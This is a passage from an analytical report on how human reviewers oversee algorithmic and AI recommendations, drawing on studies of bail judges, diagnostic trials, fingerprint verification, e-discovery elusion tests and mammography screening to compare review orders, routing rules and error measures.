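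A recommendation gives a decision-maker someone or something else to blame if the decision turns out badly. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared Kentucky bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that the recommendations changed decisions even when the algorithm's risk prediction stayed the same. The judges had therefore learned nothing new about the defendant's risk. Albright argues that the recommendations reduced judges' liability for mistakes. This fits the results, but the data do not show the judges' motives.

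Lee and colleagues report that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the lenient default and impose harsher conditions on Black defendants than on comparable White defendants.

Elections provide further evidence about blame. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but soon returned to normal. Misconduct rates hardly changed. An elected judge has reason to fear releasing someone who then commits a crime, because voters may hear about it. Voters are unlikely to hear about a jailed defendant who would have behaved well, since nobody can know who that is.

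De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which making people accountable reduced automation bias, and suggest that this matters for elected judges, but the election results suggest the opposite. Perhaps people examine evidence more carefully when they expect to explain how they decided, but choose the safest option when they expect blame for a bad result. If so, an agency that wants reviewers to correct errors would do better to examine how they reached a decision than to punish them whenever an override turns out badly.

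A reviewer may be able to accept an output with one click, but disagreeing may require them to open the file, check the records and find a supervisor. Suppose a reviewer handles 60 cases a day and doubts 12 of them. If each doubt takes ten minutes to pursue, all 12 take two hours. A reviewer with a daily quota would have to drop some of them, with no way to know beforehand which ones would have led to a correction.

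### Requiring reasons for agreement too

An employer could ask the reviewer for a written reason both when accepting the output and when rejecting it. In the formula above, c is the extra effort of an override, so it falls to zero if both choices take equally long to explain. If the reviewer were also blamed equally for wrongly accepting and wrongly overriding, they would go back to overriding whenever the output seemed more likely wrong than right. The rule would not correct unequal blame or help a reviewer tell a good output from a bad one.

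Explaining all 60 decisions would also take two hours a day at two minutes per reason, compared with 12 minutes for explaining only the six overrides. Reviewers would probably start pasting in a stock sentence. A quicker version would ask for reasons for every override and a random tenth of acceptances. Reviewers could still write fewer reasons by agreeing, so this would reduce the imbalance without removing it.

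The content of reviewers' reasons matters more than their number, because reviewers may repeat the software's arguments, as many analysts did in the Anthropic trial. A better form might ask reviewers to name one relevant fact the software did not have, or to state that there was none. A call worker in Allegheny County could write down something the caller had said, but a participant in Sele and Chugunova's experiment would have had no such fact to report.

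## Whether the reviewer should judge before seeing the output

A recruiter who sees "reject" before opening a CV may read it looking for reasons to reject. One remedy is to have the recruiter decide before seeing the recommendation. This may help for some tasks, but experiments testing it have had mixed results, and in one of them doctors who judged first caught fewer errors.

### Four orders for the same review

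Suppose the software recommends rejecting an applicant. The employer could arrange the recruiter's review in at least four ways.

| Order | Steps | What it records | Error it should reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output shown with the case | Recruiter sees the CV and "reject" together, then decides | One decision | The recruiter's own mistakes, when the software is right |
| Own judgement first | Recruiter decides, sees "reject", then keeps or changes the decision | Two decisions, and any change between them | Accepting wrong output because it was there from the start |
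| Output on request | Recruiter reads the CV and clicks to see the recommendation if they want it | Whether they asked, and one decision | Rejecting good advice because it was unwelcome |
| Output hidden throughout | Recruiter decides alone, and someone else compares the answers later | Two separate opinions | Any influence of wrong output on the recruiter |

Showing the reviewer the output along with the case leaves the least evidence of how the output affected the decision. If the system recommends rejecting an applicant and the recruiter does so, the employer can't tell whether the recruiter agreed or deferred to the system. If the recruiter records one decision before seeing the output and another after, the employer can at least count how often seeing the output changed a right decision to a wrong one, and how often it changed a wrong decision to a right one.

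Comparing the recruiter's first answer with the software's output is much less informative if the software can see that answer, because its output is then no longer a separate opinion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* that doctors' input can move an AI toward either accurate or harmful recommendations.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) point out in *To Trust or to Think* that people sometimes resist advice they didn't ask for, which is the case for giving advice only on request. But people may also avoid asking when the answer could be awkward. *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI's predictions of default. According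 to the D^3 Institute at Harvard, they willingly used the predictions but avoided the explanations when fairness conflicted with their financial incentives. A recruiter who suspects that a score depends on age might likewise avoid asking for an explanation.

Hiding the software's output throughout fully protects the recruiter's judgement from its influence, but the recruiter then gets no help from the software. Someone also has to settle every disagreement between the two, and any error they both make goes uncaught.

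### Making people think before they accept advice

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 online workers photos of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient in each meal with the most carbohydrate, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice, which was wrong for a quarter of the meals because the AI had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. Someone who looked carefully at the photo could see what the AI had missed.

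In some rounds the workers saw the advice and an explanation immediately. In others they had to answer first and could then change their answer, or had to click to see the advice, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. Buçinca and colleagues call these three designs cognitive forcing because they are meant to make people think when they decide. The table gives the results for picking the high-carbohydrate ingredient.

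| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected. They still did far worse in these cases than people who had no AI, so a lot of the AI's users must have given up, or never formed, an answer they would have got right alone.

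Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages in the table imply that when its advice was correct, people were right about 72% of the time if they saw it immediately and about 67% if they had to think first. Forcing seems to have made them reject more bad advice and also some good advice. If the same rates held for a system that was wrong only once in 20 cases, people would get about 69% right with immediate advice and 65% with forcing. This is a rough calculation from rounded averages, and the drop on correct advice may be chance. The pattern resembles the trade-off among the sceptical workers who checked emissions figures.

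The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports interrupting people in some way, but not judging first in particular. In an earlier study by Green and Chen, which Buçinca and colleagues cite, people decided better when they saw the advice after making their own decision. That study supports judging first more directly.

Workers handled wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an employer that introduces such a design should expect complaints. Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy demanding thought. That holds for the full task of choosing both ingredients, but when the AI was wrong, the half of workers who enjoy such thought less improved nearly as much at finding the high-carbohydrate ingredient (from 9% to 26%) as the other half (from 8% to 29%).

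### Doctors and a failing heart-sound system

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) tested the effect of judging first in isolation. In this trial, 48 physicians classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had scripted its answers to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

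Half of the physicians saw the AI's answer before each recording. The others listened, gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then answered again.

Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, physicians who judged before seeing the AI's answer had a final accuracy of 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Every AI answer in that block was wrong, so these figures are also error detection rates.

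The physicians' accuracy in classifying the sounds before they saw the AI's output did not change significantly across the four blocks, and from the second block onwards it was higher than their accuracy with the AI's help. The loss occurred after they saw the output, when they changed right answers to wrong ones.

In the first block, the reviewers instead lowered the system's accuracy from 90% to 81%. They must have wrongly changed between 10% and 21% of its correct outputs, depending on how often they caught its one error.

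The 13-point gap in the last block is uncertain, because a simple comparison of the two averages, with 24 people in each group, gives a p-value of about 0.09. Schlicker and colleagues did find a statistically significant change in the difference between the groups over the four blocks. The groups did about equally well over the whole experiment, so those who judged first were probably slightly ahead in earlier blocks.

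There are other reasons for caution. More than a third of the "physicians" were final-year medical students. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was broken, so the AI's errors may not fully explain the results. And few hospitals will encounter a system that is wrong every time. Concluding from this trial that judging first does harm would be a stretch, but judging first clearly didn't help.

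### Why a correct first answer may not survive

Writing down an answer before seeing the output does little good if the reviewer can't detect the error unaided. An online worker who did not know the emissions rules might have entered the wrong figure, seen the same figure in the software's output, and become more confident in it.

The physicians had a different difficulty, because their first answers were mostly right. A disagreement told them that either they or the AI had made a mistake, without telling them which. How a sensible person resolves that depends on how accurate they believe each side to be. Let s be the system's accuracy and r the reviewer's, and suppose that their errors are independent and that there are only two possible answers. Then:

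P(system right, if they disagree) = s(1 − r) ÷ [s(1 − r) + r(1 − s)]

For a physician who is right 75% of the time, this gives:

| System's accuracy | Share of cases in which they disagree | Chance that the system is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (as advertised) | 27% | 89% |
| 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 60% | 45% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0% | 75% | 0% |

A physician who believed the advertised figure would have been justified in deferring in nearly every disagreement. The physicians deferred less often than that, which kept the final accuracy above zero.

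To stop deferring to the AI, the physicians needed to notice that it had changed. Only six of the 48 mentioned declining reliability without prompting, and 18 did so when the researchers asked about changes in the system, even though the change seems hard to miss. In this example, disagreements rise from about three recordings in ten to seven or eight. The physicians got no feedback on the right answers. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that some blamed themselves, since confidence in the first answers fell sooner than trust in the AI, even though those answers had not become less accurate.

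Disagreements with the AI were easier to resolve in the meal task, because a worker could look at the photo again and see the ingredient the AI had missed. A physician has nothing similar to check when an AI answers only "normal". Judging first therefore looks more promising for errors that a second look can settle, such as a misread licence, than for differences of opinion.

The recorded first answers may be useful even when the reviewer then defers to the system. A hospital that logged them could detect a rise in disagreements with the system across all its physicians, even if most of them noticed nothing individually.

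### Judging first with a candidate list

Forensic scientists have developed a stricter form of judging first, called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner studies the crime-scene mark alone and notes its features before seeing any print to compare it with. After that, the examiner may make only limited changes to the notes and documents each one, according to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version that orders all the relevant information, starting with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

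Having fingerprint examiners analyze a blurred mark before they see the clear print is meant to prevent circular reasoning. An examiner who has seen the clear print may start to see its features in the mark where they don't exist. *Biased and Biasing* links the FBI's greater emphasis on this order to its mistaken identification of Brandon Mayfield.

The Dutch police have built part of the procedure into their search software. Gibb and Riemen (2023) explain in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* that an examiner sees the candidate's print only after finishing the analysis of the mark. The software also hides names but still displays a score. The police were considering removing the score and shuffling the list, which Gibb and Riemen say needs more research.

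In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka go further for face searches. They would hide the scores, randomise the order and show the candidates one at a time, so that reviewers don't just pick whichever face looks closest. Alternatively, the software could reveal the scores after the reviewer records a decision, and the reviewer would document any change to it.

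| Change | Tested or proposed |
|---|---|
| Analyse the mark before seeing a candidate | In routine use by the Dutch police; Gibb and Riemen describe a practice, not a trial |
| Shuffle the order | Proposed; researchers have shuffled fingerprint lists to test for bias, and examiners still made false identifications mainly near the top |
| Hide the scores | Proposed; the fingerprint and face experiments altered the scores instead of removing them |
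| Show candidates one at a time | Proposed for face searches, based on research into eyewitness line-ups |
| Reveal scores later and document changes | Proposed for face searches |

Documenting a change makes the output's influence visible, though Stewart and Kukucka acknowledge that it does not prevent bias. Suppose a recruiter rates an applicant eight out of ten, sees that the software's score is 55 out of 100, and lowers the rating to five. The record would contain both ratings and the reason for the change. An employer could also allow a change only if the recruiter names something in the file that they had missed. This rule would block some bad changes but also some good ones, since a reviewer can be right to defer to an accurate system without being able to say what they overlooked.

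### What the reviewer loses when the order is hidden

A good ranking saves work. Gibb and Riemen discuss an algorithm that puts 95% of the matches it finds in first place. Suppose the other 5% are spread evenly over the rest of a list of 20. An examiner who starts at the top will reach the match after 1.5 comparisons on average, compared with 10.5 if the list is shuffled. But examiners who nearly always find the match in first place may pay less attention to the candidates below it, or skip them, which is the danger shuffling is meant to address. If the examiner has to compare all 20 prints anyway, shuffling adds much less work.

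For the employer with 200 applicants, the loss could be much worse. The software's shortlist of 20 in the earlier example contained 15 of the 20 suitable people. If the employer shuffled all 200 applications and the recruiter read only the first 20, they would find two suitable people on average. It makes more sense to let the software choose the shortlist and then shuffle those 20 files. That way, the applicant ranked 19th isn't automatically read near the end, when the recruiter may be tired, but shuffling doesn't help suitable applicants the software left off the shortlist.

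Scores also carry information, such as how close the applicants on either side of the cutoff are. Removing them may conflict with the AI Act's requirement that reviewers be able to interpret the output. Showing them only after the recruiter has recorded an opinion avoids both problems but slows the review.

### Explanations are part of what the reviewer sees

An employer that decides when to reveal a recommendation must also decide whether to reveal the reasons for it. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Harvard Business School, tested this with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social enterprises. In the study, 228 people screened 48 entries to a competition on health equity. The AI model GPT-4 recommended passing 20 entries and failing 28. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a bare recommendation, and a recommendation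 with written reasons. A timer allowed two and a half minutes per entry.

Three of the five criteria were questions of fact, such as whether the entrants had built a prototype. The other two were matters of opinion, including whether an entry was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. The table shows how often the screeners' decisions matched the AI's.

| AI's recommendation | AI hidden | Bare recommendation | With reasons |
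|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 59% | About 80% | About 80% |
| Fail on a matter of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Most of the increase came from the recommendation itself. Reasons added little overall, but they had a clear effect on rejections based on opinion, where screeners without AI had mostly disagreed with GPT-4. That pattern makes sense if people check the claims they can. A screener can look for a prototype in the application but can't easily refute a fluent paragraph about weak quality in two and a half minutes. Lane and colleagues describe the reasons as plausible text that GPT-4 generated along with its decision, so they don't record how it reached that decision.

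Experts were not noticeably better than the others at resisting the reasons. In the sessions where the researchers tracked mouse clicks, screeners who clicked more when they saw reasons were more likely to overrule a factual rejection. They may have found evidence against the AI by looking harder, or looked harder because they already disagreed.

These entries had no agreed right answer, so more agreement does not necessarily mean more error. The nearest substitute was outside judges' quality ratings. In the early version of the paper, screeners who saw recommendations without reasons chose better entries than either of the other groups. The later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that both groups with AI did better than the group without, that adding reasons brought no further gain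 in quality, and that the reasons may have led people to reject more of the promising but unconventional ideas.

In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) says the research shows that explanations may lead to worse decisions than recommendations alone. Wright describes the participants as 228 experienced evaluators, but 156 of them were non-experts, mostly undergraduates on a business course. The narrower finding that holds in both versions of the paper is that explanations made people agree more without improving their choices.

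The meal experiment can't confirm this, because everyone who received advice also received an explanation. The explanations did refer to ingredients that people could look for in the photo. For factual criteria, Lane and colleagues similarly propose reasons that point to the text of the application. For matters of opinion, they suggest tentative comments that present several views, but they didn't test either format.

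Lane and colleagues' figures also allow a rough estimate of the extra work involved in hiding the output throughout. Screeners without AI disagreed with GPT-4 on 46% of decisions, so comparing their decisions afterward would leave about 22 of the 48 entries to settle for each screener who read them all. MIT Solve already works this way with people, since two screeners normally judge each entry separately and meet only if they disagree. After the experiment, several screeners asked for a compromise in which they would form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. The researchers think this could encourage critical thinking, especially on matters of opinion, but would probably take more time and effort per entry.

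## Choosing which cases reach a reviewer

Asking reviewers to record an opinion before they see the output makes each review slower. An employer with a fixed number of reviewers then has to review fewer cases or hurry through them all.

Suppose 10,000 applications arrive and each takes six minutes to review properly. Reviewing them all would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's working time. An employer with only 100 hours could spend 36 seconds on each application. If twice as many people applied the following year, the same 100 hours would allow 18 seconds each.

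The employer could instead spend six minutes on each of 1,000 applications and leave 9,000 unread. Suppose the software makes 500 errors, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see in six minutes but only 12% in 36 seconds. If they skimmed every application, they would catch 60 errors. A random 1,000 applications would contain about 50 errors, and careful reviewers would catch about 30 of them. But if the employer could choose 1,000 applications that contained 200 of the errors, careful reviewers would catch 120. With these numbers, carefully reviewing a tenth of the applications catches more errors than skimming them all if that tenth contains more than a fifth of the errors.

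### Four rules for choosing cases

Suppose the software shortlists 200 of the 10,000 applicants and rejects the other 9,800. The table compares four rules, at six minutes per case.

| Rule | Time | Errors it can reach | Errors it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 1,000 hours | All of them, including confident errors | None, but hurried reviewers notice fewer |
| Review the shortlist | 20 hours | Unsuitable people on the shortlist, including those the software scored very highly | Every suitable person the software rejected |
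| Review cases near the cutoff or with low system confidence | 50 hours for 500 cases | Close calls on both sides of the cutoff, and cases the software found hard | Confident errors |
| Review a random sample that includes rejected cases | 30 hours for 300 cases | Any kind of error, if the case is in the sample | Errors in all the other cases |

A confident error is a wrong output that the software rates as high-confidence. For example, a garbled scan might give an excellent engineer a score of 5 out of 100. If the software rates that score as high-confidence and it is far from the cutoff, a rule that selects only doubtful cases will never send the engineer's file to a reviewer.

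A score near the cutoff is not necessarily a low-confidence score. An applicant one point below the cutoff may have a very precise score, while the score of one 30 points below may be little better than a guess. Software that can recognise an unreadable CV and report low confidence would send the engineer's file to a reviewer after all.

Reviewers who check cases near the cutoff will probably find a lot of errors, but many will be minor. If the cutoff is 200 applicants and the scores are roughly right, the applicants ranked 200th and 201st are about equally suitable, so swapping them changes little for the employer. Errors far from the cutoff may be rarer, but they can exclude the best applicant.

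The employer can combine these rules. Reviewing the 200 people on the shortlist, 500 rejected applicants near the cutoff and 300 of the other rejected applicants, chosen at random, would take 100 hours. The random sample is for estimating how many errors the other rules miss. It will correct few errors itself, because it includes only about 3% of the applicants it is drawn from.

### The elusion test

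In US lawsuits, lawyers have a standard method, called an elusion test, for estimating how many relevant documents a search missed. Each side must hand over documents relevant to the dispute, and a company may have hundreds of thousands to search. Search terms or software select the likely ones. The law firm Sidley describes the elusion test as a review of a random sample from the "null set", the documents that matched no search term or that reviewers judged irrelevant. The sample typically has 1,000 to 2,400 documents.

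An employer can do the same with rejected applicants. Suppose reviewers read 300 of the 9,800 rejected applications, chosen at random, and find no errors. If a share p of all the rejections were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be:

(1 − p)^300

When p is 1%, this chance is about 5%. The employer can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the rejections are wrong, which still allows up to 98 wrongly rejected people. When a sample contains no errors, dividing three by the sample size gives a quick estimate of this upper limit on the error rate. Lowering the limit from 98 people to ten would mean reading about 2,500 files, which would take 250 hours.

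Software with a 1% error rate among rejected applicants can still miss a large share of the suitable ones. If 150 of the 200 people on the shortlist are suitable and the software wrongly rejected another 98, it missed 40% of the suitable applicants. Reviewers therefore need to compare the number of errors in the rejected pile with the number of suitable applicants found, as well as with the size of the pile. In a worked example from *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by ACEDS, an association for legal technology specialists, reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 from the discard pile. This implies that the pile contains between 60 and 810 such documents, and that the search found between 83% and 99% of all the relevant documents.

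A court ruling published by FindLaw, in a dispute between the companies O2COOL and Deal Genius, describes a null set of 590,706 documents. Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of them and found two that it should have handed over. The same calculation suggests that the whole set contained about 490 such documents, although the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 1,800.

The ACEDS example assumes that reviewers judge every sampled document correctly, but reviewers of job applications will make mistakes. If they notice only 60% of wrong rejections, a sample in which they find none is compatible with about 160 wrong rejections instead of 98. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* adds that sampling only the discard pile can make a search look more complete than it is, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers accepted and rejected. The employer would therefore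 also recheck some of the shortlist, because some of the 150 "suitable" people may be unsuitable.

Finding an error in one case can lead to corrections in others. If two of the 300 sampled files are garbled scans, the employer can search the other 9,500 for scans with the same fault.

### When people make confident predictions worse

Even when reviewers have time for more cases, sending them more can increase errors if they do worse than the software on the extra cases. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) developed a way to identify those cases and tested it on fact-checking.

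In the first stage, 1,501 US adults each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw the probability that the AI model GPT-4o gave each statement, could search the web, and earned 35 cents per correct answer. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities against known answers, so about 80% of the statements given a probability of 80% were true.

From these answers, Agarwal and colleagues estimated V(x), the chance that a person is right when the AI gives a probability of x. The AI alone is right with a chance of x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The rule is then:

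let the AI decide if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x); otherwise ask a person

When the AI gives a statement a probability of 50%, it is right half the time, while people were right 62% of the time, so a person should decide. At 81%, the AI is right 81% of the time and people were right about 79% of the time, so the AI should decide alone. Under the best rule, only statements with a probability between 33% and 69% went to people.

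In the second stage, the researchers tried several arrangements with new participants.

| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without it | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

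Dividing the work between people and the AI beat leaving everything to the AI by 1.6 percentage points, but nearly all the benefit came from choosing the right cases to give people. Showing them the AI's probability in those cases made no significant difference, probably because a probability near 50% gives them little information.

People under-responded to the AI's confident predictions and would have been right more often if they had simply followed them. They also put in less effort, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%.

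People under-responded mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Of the statements they rated as definitely true, 16% were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. The reduced effort seems to have done only modest harm. In the earlier study of radiologists, by two of the same researchers, the main problem was instead that experts gave the AI too little weight. An employer would therefore have to estimate V(x) for its own reviewers before deciding which cases to withhold from them.

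It would also need calibrated probabilities, which may be harder to get than in the fact-checking study, where the researchers knew the right answer for every statement. An employer that never looks at rejected applicants can't know whether 95% of those given a 95% chance of being unsuitable are in fact unsuitable. Reviewing a random sample of applicants from below the cutoff provides some of that information, if reviewers can judge suitability well enough.

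Routing cases by confidence alone doesn't guarantee good results, even when the probabilities are calibrated. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers fixed rules for combining the probabilities of two forecasters, such as a person and an AI. It proves that any rule that doesn't essentially always follow the same forecaster will, in some possible situations, do worse than the less accurate of the two. This includes rules that follow whichever forecaster is very confident. The theorem only rules out a guarantee across every conceivable situation, and combinations often work in practice, but it is a good reason to test a routing rule before relying on it.

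How many cases should go to people depends on how good the software is. Agarwal and colleagues predicted what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o and people responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. With web access, Sol alone matched the official answers for 86.4% of statements. Sending people the 13.9% of statements on which they should do better would raise this to only 86.7%, and having people decide every case with Sol's help would lower it to 83.0%.

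Even these small benefits may be overstated. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the official answer was incorrect or ambiguous in 12 of them.

The figures also suggest roughly how many confident errors would remain. People would judge 13.9% of the statements and get about a third of those wrong, which is between 4% and 5% of all statements. The overall error rate would be about 13%, so well over half of the apparent errors would be in statements that no person saw. Even with the rule that gives the best accuracy, reviewers would still need to check a random sample to find those errors.

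### Mammograms sorted by risk score

Breast cancer screening provides the best evidence on routing in real use. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to one in which an AI first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

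Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this reduced the radiologists' reading by 44% and increased the number of cancers found by 29%. Finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening missed fewer dangerous ones, so the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening.

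Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a final count of 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. AusDoc's headline called this difference a 12% cut, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse than standard screening, and it did.

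Screening also found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, a statistically significant difference. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. Radiologists therefore seem to have done at least as well with little more than half the reading. But the trial can't separate the effect of routing from that of the marks on the scans, and some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm.

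MASAI kept one reader for every scan, so a radiologist could still catch a cancer that the AI scored as low risk. In another trial, AITIC, low-risk scans went unread and radiologists read only about a third of all scans, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The study's abstract, reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer (2026), reports 63.6% less work for radiologists and 7.3 cancers found per 1,000 women, up from 6.3. However, the share of women called back for more tests rose by 14.8%, more than the trial's target allowed. The number of cancers found also doesn't show how many remained in the unread scans, which only later diagnoses can reveal.

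Some cancers receive low scores. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 interval cancers and the AI's output for the original scans. The AI marked the right place in 16 and the wrong place in 11, and it apparently gave most or all of the other 19 a score of 7 or less. Human readers might not have found those either. Even knowing that cancer had developed, radiologists who looked back at the scans saw no sign of it in 19 of the 46, though these may not be the same 19.

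An agency can also search the rejected pile selectively. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, an AI selected women whose mammograms were clear but whose risk looked high. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that those who then had an MRI scan had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure" than those who did not. An MRI scan goes further than a second look at the same mammogram because it provides new information. But a selective search can't replace a random sample, because it misses women whom the AI wrongly rates as low-risk.

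In November 2026 England launched a larger trial, which should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### What a second reviewer adds

The standard Swedish procedure relies on a second radiologist catching what the first one misses. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss 16% of errors (0.4 × 0.4), so together they catch 84%. If they miss the same errors, together they still catch only 60%.

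Most pairs fall in between, partly because some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching an easy one and a 30% chance of catching a hard one. Each reviewer still catches 60% overall. Two reviewers working separately catch 99% of the easy errors and 51% of the hard ones, or 75% overall.

When both reviewers see the same output, they are more likely to miss the same errors. Both may give estimates close to the same wrong score or accept the same plausible explanation. A second reviewer who also sees the first one's decision has another reason to agree. Hiding the output and the earlier decision removes these influences, but both reviewers may still miss an error if the case is hard or the file lacks a fact they need.

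The benefit also depends on what happens when the reviewers disagree. The figures below assume that each reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 10% of correct outputs, and that the reviewers make their mistakes independently.

| Arrangement | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 10% |
| Two reviewers, and either can override | 84% | 19% |
| Two reviewers, and both must agree to override | 36% | 1% |
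| Two reviewers, and a third settles disagreements | 65% | 3% |

Two reviewers catch the often-quoted 84% of errors only if either can override the software alone, which nearly doubles the false alarms. Adding a third person to settle disagreements mainly prevents false alarms and barely improves detection. An employer that requires both reviewers to agree before overriding the software will catch fewer errors than it did with one reviewer. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches has the opposite effect, because either person can stop a false match.

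Second reviews also take time. With 100 hours, an employer can review 1,000 cases once or 500 cases twice. If errors are spread evenly, reviewing every case once catches 60% of them, while reviewing half the cases twice catches at most 42%. A second review is therefore a better use of time when errors are concentrated in a few cases or are especially harmful. MASAI used its second radiologists in roughly this way.

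### Blind verification of fingerprints

In blind verification, a second examiner repeats a comparison without knowing the first examiner's decision. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) estimated how well this would work by giving the same difficult pairs of prints to many examiners separately. Each of the 169 examiners compared about 100 pairs.

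The examiners made only six false identifications, and no two examiners made the same one. One of the misidentified pairs went to 30 examiners and another to 26, and only one in each group wrongly declared a match. Blind verification should therefore catch nearly all mistakes of this kind.

Wrong exclusions, in which an examiner decides that two prints from the same finger don't match, were much more common and more often repeated. They made up 5.3% of all decisions on matching pairs. Ulery and colleagues estimate that two examiners would both wrongly exclude the same pair 0.85% of the time, about three times the rate expected if their mistakes were independent. A blind second examiner would therefore repeat only about 16% of wrong exclusions.

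A newer study with 156 examiners, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), found almost the same thing. Second examiners repeated none of the false identifications and 15% of the wrong exclusions. The prints came from searches of the FBI's current database, so the result applies fairly directly to candidate lists. One examiner made most of the false identifications, and a laboratory might never discover such a problem without a second opinion.

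Both studies compared separate answers after the fact and did not test verification as laboratories do it. Crime Scene Investigator Network's *How Reliable Are Latent Fingerprint Examiners?* reports that when independent reviewers verified the decisions in research by the Miami-Dade Police Department, no false identifications remained, but 3% of true matches were still missed.

Professional guidelines in force at the time of the 2011 study required a second examiner to verify identifications but made verifying exclusions optional. Many organisations didn't verify exclusions, partly because there were so many. A second examiner who receives only identifications also knows what the first one decided. Ulery and colleagues recommend mixing different kinds of decision so that the second examiner can't tell what the first one decided.

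Leaving exclusions unchecked may also explain why many examiners didn't know about their own mistakes. In the test, 85% wrongly excluded at least one matching pair, but 65% said they weren't aware of having done so since their training.

An employer could blind its elusion test in the same way, by mixing the 300 rejected applications with some from the shortlist and hiding the scores. Otherwise, reviewers will know that the software rejected everyone in the pile.

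## Measuring how many errors reviewers catch

Reviewers and their employers seldom learn about the errors that reviewers miss. Employers can most easily measure the override rate, because the software can log every change. But as with the bail judges, reviewers with the same override rate can get very different results.

Suppose two offices each review 10,000 outputs from a system that is wrong 5% of the time, and both override 5% of the outputs. The first office overrides all the incorrect outputs and no others, while the second overrides outputs at random.

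| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs overridden | 500 | 500 |
| Errors corrected | 500 of 500 | 25 of 500 |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed | 0 of 9,500 | 475 of 9,500 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 0 | 950 |

The second office ends up with nearly twice as many wrong decisions as the system would have made alone. The override rate hides this because it mixes good and bad overrides:

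override rate = error rate × detection rate + (1 − error rate) × false alarm rate

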